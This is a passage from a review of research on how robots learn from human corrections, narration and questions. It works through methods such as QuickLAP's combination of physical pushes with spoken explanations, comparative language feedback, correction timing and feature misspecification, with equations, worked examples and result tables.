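To apply this to the cup, we give each rule a starting weight of 0.25. The robot picks up a different cup from the table, holding it by the side, and the teacher objects. "Any cup" and "any upright object" rise to 0.475 each, and the other two fall to 0.025 each. The robot then takes a bottle from the shelf, also holding it by the side, and the teacher approves. "Any cup" rises to about 0.90. The robot made another mistake to learn this, but it could have asked about both scenes instead.

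The full method also uses memory. If the robot has tried the same action in a nearly identical situation, it uses the remembered result. Otherwise, the method combines predictions from memory, the rules and a third predictor, giving more weight to whichever has been right more often. The researchers tested it at 150 simulated sites, adding a point for each acceptable action and subtracting one for each wrong action. In new situations it averaged 0.56 points per job. Memory alone averaged 0.49 and a system given the true rule averaged 0.86, so the rules helped but left most of the gap between those two scores.

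A smaller test had a simulated robot carry out 120 jobs, 30 of them after the required rule had changed without notice.

| System | Acceptable jobs, of 120 | After the change, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory combined with rules | 96 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with memory and editable notes | 94 | 23 |
| Adapted version of DROC | 93 | 19 |

The differences are too small to rank the systems, but all three had trouble after the change. A robot can keep following a stored rule after the teacher no longer wants it to. The feedback in these experiments was only yes or no, so a teacher who says "from the top" gives the robot more information.

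### Guessing the reach from general knowledge

A robot can also use a language model to guess immediately how widely a correction applies. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to edit the list of features available to a robot's reward function. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o adds distance to the laptop, broadens it to distance to any electronic device, and removes an irrelevant bowl from the list.

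The researchers tested the method with sequences of five corrections and changed the objects on the table between them, so a phone might appear after the robot had learned to avoid the laptop. With all three kinds of edit, the robot learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept to it. Systems that could only add features or only remove them got worse as the corrections accumulated. Twelve people who tried all three systems also rated the one with all the edits highest for understanding what they intended.

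But the researchers had assigned the preferences, and all of them were common sense: keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper, and a bowling ball away from glass. GPT-4o could probably have guessed these without a teacher. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a robot most needs a teacher for.

Teachers can reduce the guesswork by stating the rule themselves. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compares simulated learners that build toy trucks. Some received general statements such as "dump trucks have a dumper", while others received only "use this instead of that" and stored each correction as a single case. The learners that received general statements needed less data. However, the learners that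 stored cases had no way to generalise from them, and the simulated teacher always stated a true rule, whereas a person may say "never" when they mean "not today".

To catch rules that are too broad, researchers need tests in which the right response is to ignore the correction. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) built such tests for text models in *RLVF*. After giving a model feedback about how to answer Python coding questions, they also asked it about C++ libraries, a topic similar enough that the model might wrongly apply the feedback. For the cup, a similar test would use a mug full of coffee, since a grasp from the top could put the gripper in the coffee. The experiments with DROC, MEMO and ARCHITECT mostly measured success on tasks where stored lessons should help, so they would rarely reveal this kind of error.

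A robot may also store the right rule and fail to follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only the rules relevant to each task, in plain language, and the agents complied with 54% of the users' preferences. Compliance rose to 70% when each rule came with a definition of where it applied and the system checked the agent's work against it. If a robot grasps the cup by its side again tomorrow, its stored notes may show whether it misunderstood the correction or understood it but failed to act on it.

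## Can a robot infer the goal behind a correction?

A robot that stores a correction as a written rule has to choose one interpretation of it. Another approach treats the correction as evidence about the person's reward function, a numerical description of what they care about. The robot updates its estimate of this function after each correction and plans the movement that scores best. It can then follow "stay away from the cones" when the cones have moved or a lorry is in the way.

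The teacher doesn't have to phrase the correction as a command. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues split free-form remarks into positive or negative sentiment about features of the task and fitted a reward function to that sentiment. A complaint can therefore change the robot's estimate of the reward even if it contains no instruction.

### Why a push is ambiguous

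Most of these methods describe behaviour with a short list of features. For a car, the list might include distance from cones, position in the lane and speed. If Φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals over a trajectory ξ, the reward is

R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …,

where each weight θ represents how much the person cares about that feature. The robot knows the features and has to learn the weights.

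Suppose a semi-autonomous car is about to pass close to a traffic cone, and the driver steers away. The standard method for learning from physical corrections computes ΔΦ, the difference in features between the driver's path and the car's planned path, and adds a multiple of it to the weights. The driver's path is further from the cone, so the weight on cone distance goes up, as it should. But it also leaves the middle of the lane, so the weight on lane-keeping goes down. If there was a puddle on that side, the weight on avoiding puddles goes down too. The driver may have meant only to keep away from the cone.

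### Combining a push with an explanation

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let the driver explain the push while making it, for example by saying "Stay away from the cones!" The system asks a language model, GPT-4o, two questions about the sentence:

1. Which features is it about? GPT-4o marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant.
2. How should the weights change? For each feature, GPT-4o suggests a shift μ and gives its confidence in that shift, from 0 to 1.

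Both times, GPT-4o also receives the feature changes that the push caused. The system then uses Bayes' rule to combine its answers with the push. For a single feature, it looks for the change in weight, d, that maximises

d·ΔΦ − (Λ/2)·d² − (μ − d)² / (2σ²).

The first term favours moving the weight in the direction of the push. The second penalises large changes to the weight, and the prior precision Λ sets how strongly. With the researchers' settings, Λ is roughly 1 for a feature the sentence is about and roughly a million for any other. The third term penalises departures from GPT-4o's suggestion. The language variance σ² is small when GPT-4o is confident and large when it isn't, so a vague sentence has less influence on the weight.

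At the maximum, the slope is zero:

ΔΦ − Λd + (μ − d)/σ² = 0.

Solving for d gives the update:

d = (σ²·ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

For a relevant feature with Λ = 1, a physical change ΔΦ of 0.5 and a suggested shift μ of 1, the push alone would raise the weight by 0.5 and the sentence alone would raise it by 1. The combined increase falls between the two, depending on the variance. The confidence values in this table apply when the constant that scales the variance is 1.

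| GPT-4o's confidence | Language variance σ² | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 1 |
| Two-thirds | 0.25 | (0.125 + 1) / 1.25 = 0.9 |
| One-third | 4 | (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6 |
| None | Very large | About 0.5 |

Now suppose the same push changed lane-keeping by −0.5, but GPT-4o marked lane-keeping as irrelevant and suggested no shift. With Λ at a million, the weight on lane-keeping falls by about half a millionth. The teacher's sentence has therefore raised the weight on cones and kept the weight on lane-keeping almost unchanged.

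QuickLAP learns from speech only when the driver also steers, which limits what it shows about spoken corrections. To keep the learning stable, the system caps the size of μ at five times the size of ΔΦ. If the driver speaks without steering, ΔΦ is zero, so the cap is zero and no weight changes. Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by speech alone to future work.

### How much the explanation helps

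The researchers first tested QuickLAP on simulated drivers who cared strongly about avoiding cones. When the car got too close to a cone, these drivers steered away and said one of six sentences, ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone." The table shows the error in the learned weights after four corrections. The middle column shows results for a version that used the sentence only to decide which features the steering was about.

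| Road | Push alone | Push, relevant features only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Abi Nader and colleagues summarise the improvement as a cut in error of over 70%, which fits only the two simpler roads. Error fell by 23% on the three-lane road, 35% on the four-lane road, and 56% in a separate simulation where a robot arm had to carry an object around an obstacle.

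Clear sentences worked better than vague ones. Averaged over the roads, the error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone", 0.28 with "Be careful", and 0.51 with the push alone. "Be careful" helped even though it doesn't mention cones, because GPT-4o was also given information showing that the push had moved the car away from a cone. When the researchers withheld the feature changes and the current weights, GPT-4o could no longer identify what vague sentences referred to, and the error rose considerably.

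Another version of the system left the push out of the final calculation but still described it to GPT-4o. It did about as well as the full system in simulation, but with people, the results depended on who was speaking.

In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated robot arm by pushing it with a 3D mouse and explaining the correction into a microphone. The full system and a version that left the push out of its calculation had similar errors, and both did better than a version that used only the push. In the main study, 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. The full system had a significantly lower error than either alternative, and participants ranked it above both. They also rated it as more understandable and collaborative than the push-only version, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

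The non-experts often spoke indirectly. One instruction was "Move to the right lane", but the feature list covers only how well the car keeps to the centre of its lane, not which lane it is in. GPT-4o therefore has little basis for suggesting a shift, and QuickLAP relies more on the push. Combining speech and pushes also helped when one participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. The two partly cancelled out, so the car didn't learn the wrong lesson. Another participant's "cone" came out as "coin", which GPT-4o resolved because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

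These results support the idea that a push and a sentence each help clarify the other. They are weaker evidence about people's own goals, because the researchers first showed participants the behaviour to teach.

Reasons can also clarify a simpler kind of feedback, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people explain their choice in their own words, so that the reward model relies less on features that just happen to accompany the behaviour they prefer.

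### Learning from "a bit faster"

Many motion corrections are comparative, meaning that the teacher asks for more or less of something than the robot has just done. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns a reward function from such sentences. Participants typed their feedback after watching a whole trajectory, so it resembles a spoken correction but does not interrupt the robot.

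The system first has to learn what the sentences mean. One neural network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and another turns a sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Each training example is a pair of trajectories, A and B, with a sentence that describes how B differs from A. Training makes ψ point in the same direction as φ_B − φ_A. At this stage, "move faster" only describes how two trajectories differ, and the system has no information about whether faster is better.

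When a person watches a trajectory and types "move faster", the system adds ψ to φ. The sum represents an imaginary trajectory that is like the one the person saw, but faster. The person presumably prefers it, and the system models this as

P(improved ≻ shown) = exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)],

where r is the reward function to be learned. If the faster trajectory scores one point more than the original, the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts r to make the preferences that people expressed more probable.

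The system also learns from what the person didn't say. Someone who types "move farther from the stove" could have commented on speed or height instead. Under reward-rational choice, this means distance from the stove was probably the most valuable thing to change. The system therefore applies the same formula to a second comparison, between the trajectory improved by the chosen sentence and trajectories improved by other sentences. In simulation, using both comparisons worked better than using either alone.

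The second comparison assumes that people mention the most important problem first. The simulated people were programmed to tend to do so, so the simulations could not test what happens when someone comments on whatever they noticed most recently. The method also has trouble with degree. Training pulls every ψ towards length 1, so the system can't easily represent "a bit faster" as a shorter step in the same direction as "much faster".

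Yang and colleagues also simulated a robot that obeyed each correction and then forgot it. The robot picked the available trajectory that best matched the requested change. Its behaviour improved at first, but over 15 rounds it could get stuck cycling through good trajectories without reaching the best one. For example, a robot might slow down to keep away from the stove, hear "faster", speed up, and drift towards the stove again. A robot that learns a reward function avoids this by accumulating all the feedback.

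Ten people then taught a real arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each typed 20 pieces of comparative feedback and separately made 20 choices between pairs of trajectories. Average ratings of the learned behaviour were 23.9% higher with comparative feedback, and each response took 11.3% less time, even with the typing. Nine people found comparative feedback time-efficient, compared with one for choosing, but eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for comparative feedback. Ratings for comparative feedback also dipped between the fifth and tenth pieces, which may be noise in such a small study.

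In a follow-up, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, had the robot choose which trajectory to show next. This requires a prediction of what the person will say. In their model, a sentence is more likely the better it matches the difference between the trajectory on show and the person's ideal one. The robot picks the trajectory τ with the largest value of

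H(l | τ) − E[H(l | τ, θ)],

where l is the person's reply and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the reply. The second is low when a person who knows their own preferences would find the reply obvious. If the robot already knows that the person likes slow movements, showing a fast one is a waste of time, because the reply will be "slower".

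In simulation, the robot learned faster this way than from randomly chosen trajectories. In a study with ten new participants, average ratings were 8.31% higher. A robot doing real work can use this method less freely, because the most informative movement may be one it predicts the person will dislike.

### What the moment of a correction reveals

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether the moment at which a person chooses to correct a robot helps it infer the person's goal. All the corrections were physical. The 120 participants supervised an arm that placed blocks in coloured holes, and they could take hold of it and move it at any time. The researchers had planned the arm's movements in advance, and some ended slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. The data came from the group's earlier experiment on how a robot's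 competence and legibility affect corrections. Participants made 3,585 corrections, but the analysis used only the first one in each trial.

The researchers compared three models:

- The "when" model uses the moment at which the person took hold of the arm.
- The "where" model uses the position of the gripper at that moment and the direction in which the person first moved it. From these it predicts where the person will let go, and from that the goal.
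- The "combined" model uses both.

To use timing, a robot needs to know when people would intervene if they had a particular goal. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this from measures such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how efficient its path was. Bayes' rule then favours goals that would make an intervention at the observed moment likely. The combined model uses

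P(goal | time, touch) ∝ P(time | goal)^0.8 × P(touch | goal)^0.2,

where "touch" stands for the position and first direction.

Suppose the arm is heading for the blue hole and the person takes hold of it. Say the chance of an intervention at this moment is 0.30 if the block belongs in the red hole and 0.05 if it belongs in the blue one. If the touch fits both holes equally well, the odds are 6 to the power of 0.8, or about 4.2 to 1, in favour of red. The robot can then assign red a probability of about 81% before the person has moved the arm.

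The researchers measured how closely each model's estimate matched the positions from which a block would actually drop into the hole.

| Corrections included | Using the first touch | Using the release point |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 70%, 80% or 90% of the way through the movement | Combined model was best | Timing did not improve on "where" |
| All, including the latest | Combined model was worse than "where" | Timing did not improve on "where" |

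Participants usually let go of the gripper very close to the goal, so timing could add little to what the release point already showed. Many also waited until the end of the movement to intervene, when the gripper was often near the right hole, so the first touch was almost as informative as the release. The fixed weighting may have made the inference worse, since it gave timing an exponent of 0.8 even when position was the better clue.

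It is unclear how far this applies to speech. A person who says "the red one" has named the goal, which is rather like knowing the release point, so timing may add little. A bare "no" doesn't name the goal, so its timing might be the best clue available. But people need one or two seconds to notice a mistake and react, and by then the robot could be well past the movement they were objecting to. A robot would need a model of this delay to use Wang and colleagues' method on a "no".

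### When the robot has no feature for what the person means

These methods all choose among explanations that the robot can already represent. If the person's real concern isn't one of them, a robot using Bayes' rule still picks whichever available explanation fits best, however badly it fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In one example, a robot carrying a cup can represent the cup's distance from the table but not its angle. A person keeps twisting the gripper to hold the cup upright. The twists also raise or lower the cup a little, so the robot keeps revising its estimate of how close to the table the person wants the cup, and the arm begins to oscillate.

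Bobu and colleagues' remedy uses β, the measure of a person's reliability in reward-rational choice. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it along with the weights. The estimate is high if some set of weights makes the person's input look sensible, and low if the input looks random under every set. The robot treats a low β as a sign that its list of features is inadequate. It can then ask for clarification, ignore the correction or learn less from it.

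For a push, the robot estimates β by comparing the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the actual push, u* is the push that requires the least effort, and k and λ are constants. In a simplified case, suppose the robot knows only about distance from the table, and a person pushes it with four units of force downwards and three sideways. The squared effort is 25, compared with 16 for pushing straight down, a difference of 9. With only one unit sideways, the difference would be 1 and β̂ would be nine times as high. The larger sideways push suggests that the person wanted something unrelated to the table.

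Twelve people tested this method on a real robot arm. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what the person was trying to teach when the feature was missing, but made no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but they did not feel that the robot understood the task any better. The method limits the damage from a correction the robot can't interpret, but a robot that lacks the feature for cup angle still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

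The robot can also fail to detect that it lacks the feature a person cares about. In another test, 12 people guided the arm through a movement while keeping a coffee cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the person. From one starting position, its confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, and the robot did have a feature for that. After one such path, it was confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop. More demonstrations can expose the mistake if some of them avoid the person but not the laptop.

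A spoken correction such as "Keep it away from me" names the missing feature, whereas a push only suggests that something is missing. The experiments could not show this advantage because they used only physical corrections. A language model could add the feature to the list, as GPT-4o did when Lee and colleagues' robot was told about coffee and a laptop. QuickLAP doesn't add features. Given "move to the right lane", it relies less on the words and more on the push, although it has to interpret the push with the same incomplete list. A system that also estimated β could detect that neither signal fits and ask the driver what they meant.

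Asking already helps with a related problem, where the feature is on the robot's list but the robot has too little evidence about it. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) explains which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations about them. In simulation and with a real arm, it recovered people's reward functions significantly better than when it asked at random or simply collected demonstrations.

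### Weights and goals are not steps

QuickLAP, the comparative-language systems and Bobu and colleagues' method learn weights for how much a person values certain features of behaviour. Wang and colleagues' method learns where one block should go. None of these methods recovers a sequence of subgoals. A correction such as "no, the sponge first" is about the order of subgoals, and a robot that learns only weights can appear to understand it without doing so.

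Suppose the packing robot earns two points for each second that the sponge is in the bag and one point for each second that the pen is. It has 15 seconds, and each item takes five seconds to pack. If the sponge goes in first, it is in the bag for ten seconds and the pen for five, which scores 25. The reverse order scores 20, so the robot packs the sponge first, as the teacher asked.

Then someone moves the pen closer, so it takes two seconds to pack, and the sponge further away, so it takes eight. Sponge first now scores 19 and pen first 23, so the robot packs the pen first. It had learned that the sponge matters more than the pen, which produced the right order in the original scene. A teacher who wants the sponge in first because it won't fit past the pen would have to correct the robot again.

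An engineer could fix this by adding a feature that equals 1 whenever the pen is in the bag without the sponge. A correction could then attach a large penalty to that feature, and the robot would pack the sponge first wherever the items were. But the engineer would have to think of that ordering before the teacher mentioned it.

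## Do corrections reveal the intended steps better than narration?

No study seems to have directly compared how well a learner recovers the teacher's subgoals from corrections and from narration. For a fair comparison, researchers would first establish each teacher's plan, perhaps by asking the teacher to write down the steps and the reason for each. One learner would then hear the teacher's narration and another only the corrections, with the teacher spending equal time on both. Finally, researchers would change the scene, for instance by replacing the plastic bag with a roomy box, and test which learner better predicted what the teacher would accept.

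The evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes. One measured how much a correction adds to an instruction. Others recorded what people say while demonstrating a task, or had the robot ask about the steps.

### What a correction adds to an instruction

*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) presents BlockWorld-Repairs, a dataset of 795 short dialogues. In each, an online worker typed an instruction telling a simulated robot which of ten blocks to pick up and where to put it. The descriptions often fitted more than one block. The robot pointed at its guess, and if the guess was wrong, the worker typed a correction. Workers could correct the position in the same way. The dataset has 629 corrections of the block and 635 of the position.

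After a correction, a script gave the robot the right answer even if the correction was useless, so the dialogues alone don't show whether anyone could have understood the corrections. The researchers therefore recruited 22 people to play the robot. The participants read the dialogues, chose a block or a position, and never learned whether they were right. The researchers also tested three models on the same material.

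| Who chose | Right block from the instruction | Right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, trained on the task | 21% | 43% |

People also placed the block more accurately after a correction, with the average error falling from 3.64 to 2.77 blocks.

People scored 75% when they had the original instruction, the robot's mistaken guess and the correction, so the result doesn't show that corrections alone are better than instructions, which scored 68%. A correction such as "the block to the right" is meaningless to someone who doesn't know where the robot was pointing. Part of the gain from adding the correction may not depend on its wording, since anyone who knows that a guess was wrong can rule out one of the ten blocks.

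The study had no control group that received a second sentence of instruction written by someone who had not seen the mistake, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from responding to the error. The entries that both readers got right tended to be the longest, and those that both got wrong the shortest, which hints that extra description would have helped. No participant saw the same dialogue twice, so the results also don't show anyone changing a wrong choice to a right one.

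BlockWorld-Repairs tests whether a listener can find the right object, as a correction like "no, the other sponge" requires. It contains no sequence of subgoals, so it can't show whether a listener would learn that the sponge goes in first, or why. Its corrections were also typed rather than spoken.

The model scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one training result is still useful. Models usually learn to reproduce a whole transcript, which here included the robot's wrong guess. A learner needs to see that guess to interpret the correction, but it shouldn't learn to repeat it. When the researchers trained the models to produce only the final answer, accuracy after corrections on the full test set rose from 44% to 54% for LLaVA and from 26% to 47% for Idefics2.

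Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models on this dataset. The nearest recent results are from *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, in which Wang and Rambow (2026) tested eight models on identifying pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes from people's descriptions. In these dialogues the listener asks questions, whereas in third position repair the speaker objects to a mistake. At best, GPT-5.5 was about 25 percentage points less accurate than people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 7. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, so the gap may have narrowed.

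### What teachers say while demonstrating

In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) recorded 20 students teaching a robot to open a box and cut up a wooden banana, and analysed data from 18. Each student demonstrated both tasks twice, once by hand in front of cameras and once by moving the robot's arm. The researchers asked half the students to narrate and told the other half only that the robot could watch and listen. The table shows how much of the demonstration time the students spent talking.

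| Demonstration | Asked to narrate | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 90% | 58% |
| Moving the robot's arm | 72% | 28% |

People talked less when they had to struggle to move the robot's arm, and those who weren't asked to narrate were silent most of the time. An engineer who wants narration should therefore ask for it, and expect less of it in demonstrations where people move the arm themselves, which many robots learn from.

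Speech could help a robot find the steps if people talked during them and paused in between. When demonstrating by hand, students did talk more during steps than between them. Those asked to narrate spoke for 90% of the time during steps and 42% of the time in the gaps, and the others spoke for 50% and 21%. Both differences were statistically significant. When students moved the robot's arm, the differences were small and not significant. Those asked to narrate spoke for 68% of the time during steps and 62% in the gaps, and the others spoke for 31% and 23%.

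Saran and colleagues also measured how varied the teachers' words were, using numbers that represent the meaning of each word. The variety did not differ significantly between steps and gaps. People could still have used different words in each, because someone who talks about knives while cutting and about sore arms between cuts could have an equally varied vocabulary in both. With only nine people per group, the study could also have missed real differences.

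The researchers defined the steps themselves, 18 for the box and nine for the banana. Each was something a robot could learn as a separate skill, such as grasping the knife in its holder. The teachers may have been thinking in larger units, such as "get the knife", so the study shows when people talk during the researchers' steps, which may not match the teachers' own subgoals.

The best source on what people say when they narrate is Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration*. They asked 11 people, with and without robot programming experience, to speak aloud while moving a robot's arm through six tasks, including stacking, pouring and inserting objects. The published quotations cover all five levels of intent.

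| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Final goal | Putting the cubes into the matching shapes |
| Steps | "Let it go in a little bit, and then drop it" |
| Order | The blue cube, then the yellow, then the red |
| Purpose | "so that I can close on the edge of the cup" |
| Manner | "slowly close the gripper" |

People also described positions and directions, urged care ("Lower the object very carefully") and warned about collisions with the table or nearby boxes. Some stated preconditions, such as that the object must be in line with the hole before the gripper opens.

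This shows that narration can express any level of intent, but Ajaykumar and Huang gave no counts, so we don't know how often it does. The evidence that narration conveys purpose is also weaker than it looks, because the speaker in the table explained why they twisted the robot's gripper, which is a reason for a movement and not for a step in the plan. None of the published examples is much like "the sponge goes in first because it holds the bag open".

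A robot would also have to separate the plan from everything else people say while narrating. Participants complained about joints that would not bend further, asked themselves how to grab things, and said they were experimenting. Some narration also included corrections of the teacher's own mistakes, such as "Oops, I put the arm too far down".

### Finding where one step ends

Talking at roughly the right time still leaves the edges of a step uncertain, since people may name it before they start or after they finish. Mohseni-Kabir, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Learning of Hierarchy and Primitives for Complex Robot Tasks*, combined narration with repetition to solve this problem. Their teachers changed tyres on a mock-up of a car and named each action as they did it. For "screw nut on left hub stud", the system works as follows:

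1. It takes all the movement between the end of the previous remark and the start of the next one. This should contain the whole action, along with some movement that belongs to its neighbours.
2. It collects other occasions on which the teacher named the same action.
3. It looks for a pattern of movement that all these occasions share.
4. It discards the rest.

Suppose the teacher screws on one nut after picking it up from a table, and another after unscrewing it from a different stud. The reaching movements differ, but the screwing is similar, so the system keeps the screwing. If the teacher always did the same thing beforehand, the system could not identify where that action ended and the screwing began, so it would have to treat the two as one action or request another demonstration.

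Nine people performed 24 actions of eight types. Two of the researchers judged that 86% of the extracted movements accomplished the named action and contained no other action. The figure was 100% for large movements such as picking up a tyre, but 66% for small ones such as turning a nut. On average, the system's start and end points differed from the judges' by 12% of the original stretch of movement's length.

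This is the most direct evidence that narration can help locate steps. But the researchers had given participants written descriptions of the eight actions beforehand, so the experiment tested whether software could find known steps in a recording, not whether narration reveals how teachers would divide up the task on their own.

### Asking the teacher for the steps

A robot can also ask questions instead of waiting for narration or a correction. In *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction*, Mohan, Kirk and Laird (2016) built a learner that asks a question whenever it lacks the knowledge to continue. When it is first told to "store the blue cylinder", it asks for the goal. The teacher answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. The learner then asks for an action, carries it out, and asks for another until it reaches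 the goal.

Afterwards, the learner replays the actions in an internal simulation to work out which were needed. If the teacher had it put a cylinder in the pantry on the way to the garbage, it leaves out the pantry step. If the pantry is already open next time, the learner doesn't try to open it. After one lesson on each of three tasks, it could do them with other objects and from other starting positions. *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction* reports that knowledge learned in a similar way also transfers between tasks with similar structures.

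Because the learner is given the goal, it can work out what each step is for, but only if the stated goal includes that purpose. Suppose the teacher says the goal is to have the sponge and the pen in the bag, then tells the robot to wipe the pen before packing it. Wiping does nothing to get the pen into the bag, so the learner would drop that step, and the teacher would have to correct it next time. The researchers tested the learner only in simulation, with appropriate answers to all its questions, so the experiments do not show how well ordinary people state their goals.

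A robot can also propose a structure and ask whether it is right. In *Collaborative Learning of Hierarchical Task Networks from Demonstration and Instruction* (Mohseni-Kabir, 2015), 32 people used buttons and menus to teach a simulated robot to rotate a car's tyres. For 17 of them, the robot suggested ways of grouping the steps. When a teacher had it unscrew a nut and then put the nut down, the robot asked whether these two steps should form a single task and whether to repeat that task on the other nuts. The remaining 15 people could group steps themselves but received no suggestions.

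| Average per person | No suggestions | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of steps, first attempt | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Groups of steps, second attempt | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Commands needed, first attempt | 62 | 50 |
| Commands needed, second attempt | 51 | 27 |

People who received no suggestions created fewer than three groups, even though the tyre rotation could take 64 basic actions. They may have had more structure in mind and not bothered to enter it. If so, a teacher's silence about structure is weak evidence that there isn't any.

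Each grouping a teacher accepted added to the number of groups, so the larger number is not evidence that the robot learned what the teachers intended. Some participants later said they had at first rejected suggestions because they worried about what "yes" would do. Accepting a suggestion might likewise mean only that the teacher saw no harm in it. More groups also did not guarantee a working plan. On the second attempt, two of the 17 plans taught with suggestions failed to put the tyres in the right places, as did three of the 15 taught without them.

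Mohseni-Kabir gives an example of a suggestion that a teacher should reject. A robot is learning to make an omelette with three eggs, and after the second egg it suggests breaking all the others in the carton. The teacher's "no" corrects the proposal before the robot acts on it. This provides some of the same information as stopping the robot halfway through the carton, but doesn't waste any eggs.

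Many of these systems restricted what teachers could say by relying on buttons, menus and fixed phrases. Language models can loosen that restriction. For example, *VAL* (2023) uses GPT to parse the teacher's side of the dialogue.

### Comparing the signals point by point

The table gives the signal that seems best on each point and the kind of evidence behind that judgement.

| Point | Best signal | Evidence |
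|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the whole task | Narration | Mostly argument, supported by quotations |
| Precision about one choice | Correction | Measured for objects, as an addition to an instruction |
| Step boundaries | Narration | Measured for steps that researchers defined |
| Order | Correction, if the robot gets the order wrong | Argument |
| Purpose | A question about the goal, or narration that gives reasons | Simulation and quotations |
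| Cost to the teacher | Depends on how often the robot fails | Partial measurements |

Narration covers more of the intended steps than corrections do because it does not depend on the robot's mistakes. Corrections were also uncommon in Ramaraj and colleagues' wall-building study, where relatively few of the ten participants corrected the robot's knowledge or revised their own instructions. But the researcher playing the robot usually responded to an unfamiliar instruction by saying "I don't understand" or something similar, which gave participants less to correct than if the robot had built the wrong wall.

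*Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (2018) gives one reason to expect precise corrections. It argues that users usually know exactly what the robot did wrong, so they can direct its attention far better with specific words than with a general scolding, but it offers no measurements to support this. It also gives an example of an imprecise remark. If someone stops the robot and says only "supporting shelf", the robot has to guess whether this is a command or the name of a new object.

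No study seems to have tested whether corrections show where one step ends and the next begins. They are probably a poor guide, because a robot working in short steps may have begun the next one by the time a person reacts. A mistake can also happen in the middle of a step, where even an instant correction would not mark a boundary. Narration can be much more exact if the teacher has a way to mark the steps, such as Shi and colleagues' foot pedals.

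The claim about order depends on the earlier two-plan argument, and no experiment has tested whether real teachers behave as that argument assumes. The best evidence that a robot can learn an order from speech comes from coaching π0.7, not from corrections.

Purpose is the hardest level to recover from any of these signals. A correction can include a reason, such as a warning that a box will fall, but a teacher in a hurry can easily leave it out. A narrator has more time but may not think the reason needs stating. A robot programmed to ask for the reason is more likely to get it.

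The burden on teachers is difficult to compare because researchers have measured different parts of it. Suppose a task has 12 steps and the robot gets three wrong. Narration takes 12 sentences and correction takes three, but the person giving corrections has to watch all 12 steps and put up with three mistakes. Correction may be preferable if the mistakes are harmless, but if the robot crushes a pen, the teacher would probably rather have said something beforehand.

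Narration has drawbacks too. Teachers must divide their attention between speaking and moving the robot's arm, and their speech can be hard to transcribe. Google's software had a word error rate of 37% when the students in Saran and colleagues' study demonstrated by hand and 59% when they moved the arm. Newer software would probably do better. Teachers also differ greatly in how much they say. Teaching the walls took one participant in Ramaraj and colleagues' study 46 turns of conversation and another 223.

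Spoken corrections are easier to give than physical ones, but may help the robot less. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, their method had a 49.3% success rate when people gave only verbal corrections and 65.2% when they could also take over the arm.

### Why a robot should use all three

A robot that already has some narration can still learn a great deal from a correction, because the two tend to be informative about different things. In the earlier two-plan example, "Put in the sponge, then the pen" was only slightly more likely from a teacher who required that order (0.4 against 0.29), whereas "No, the sponge first" was 20 times as likely. If the two remarks are independent once we know the plan, the odds after both are

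(0.4 / 0.29) × 20 ≈ 28 to 1,

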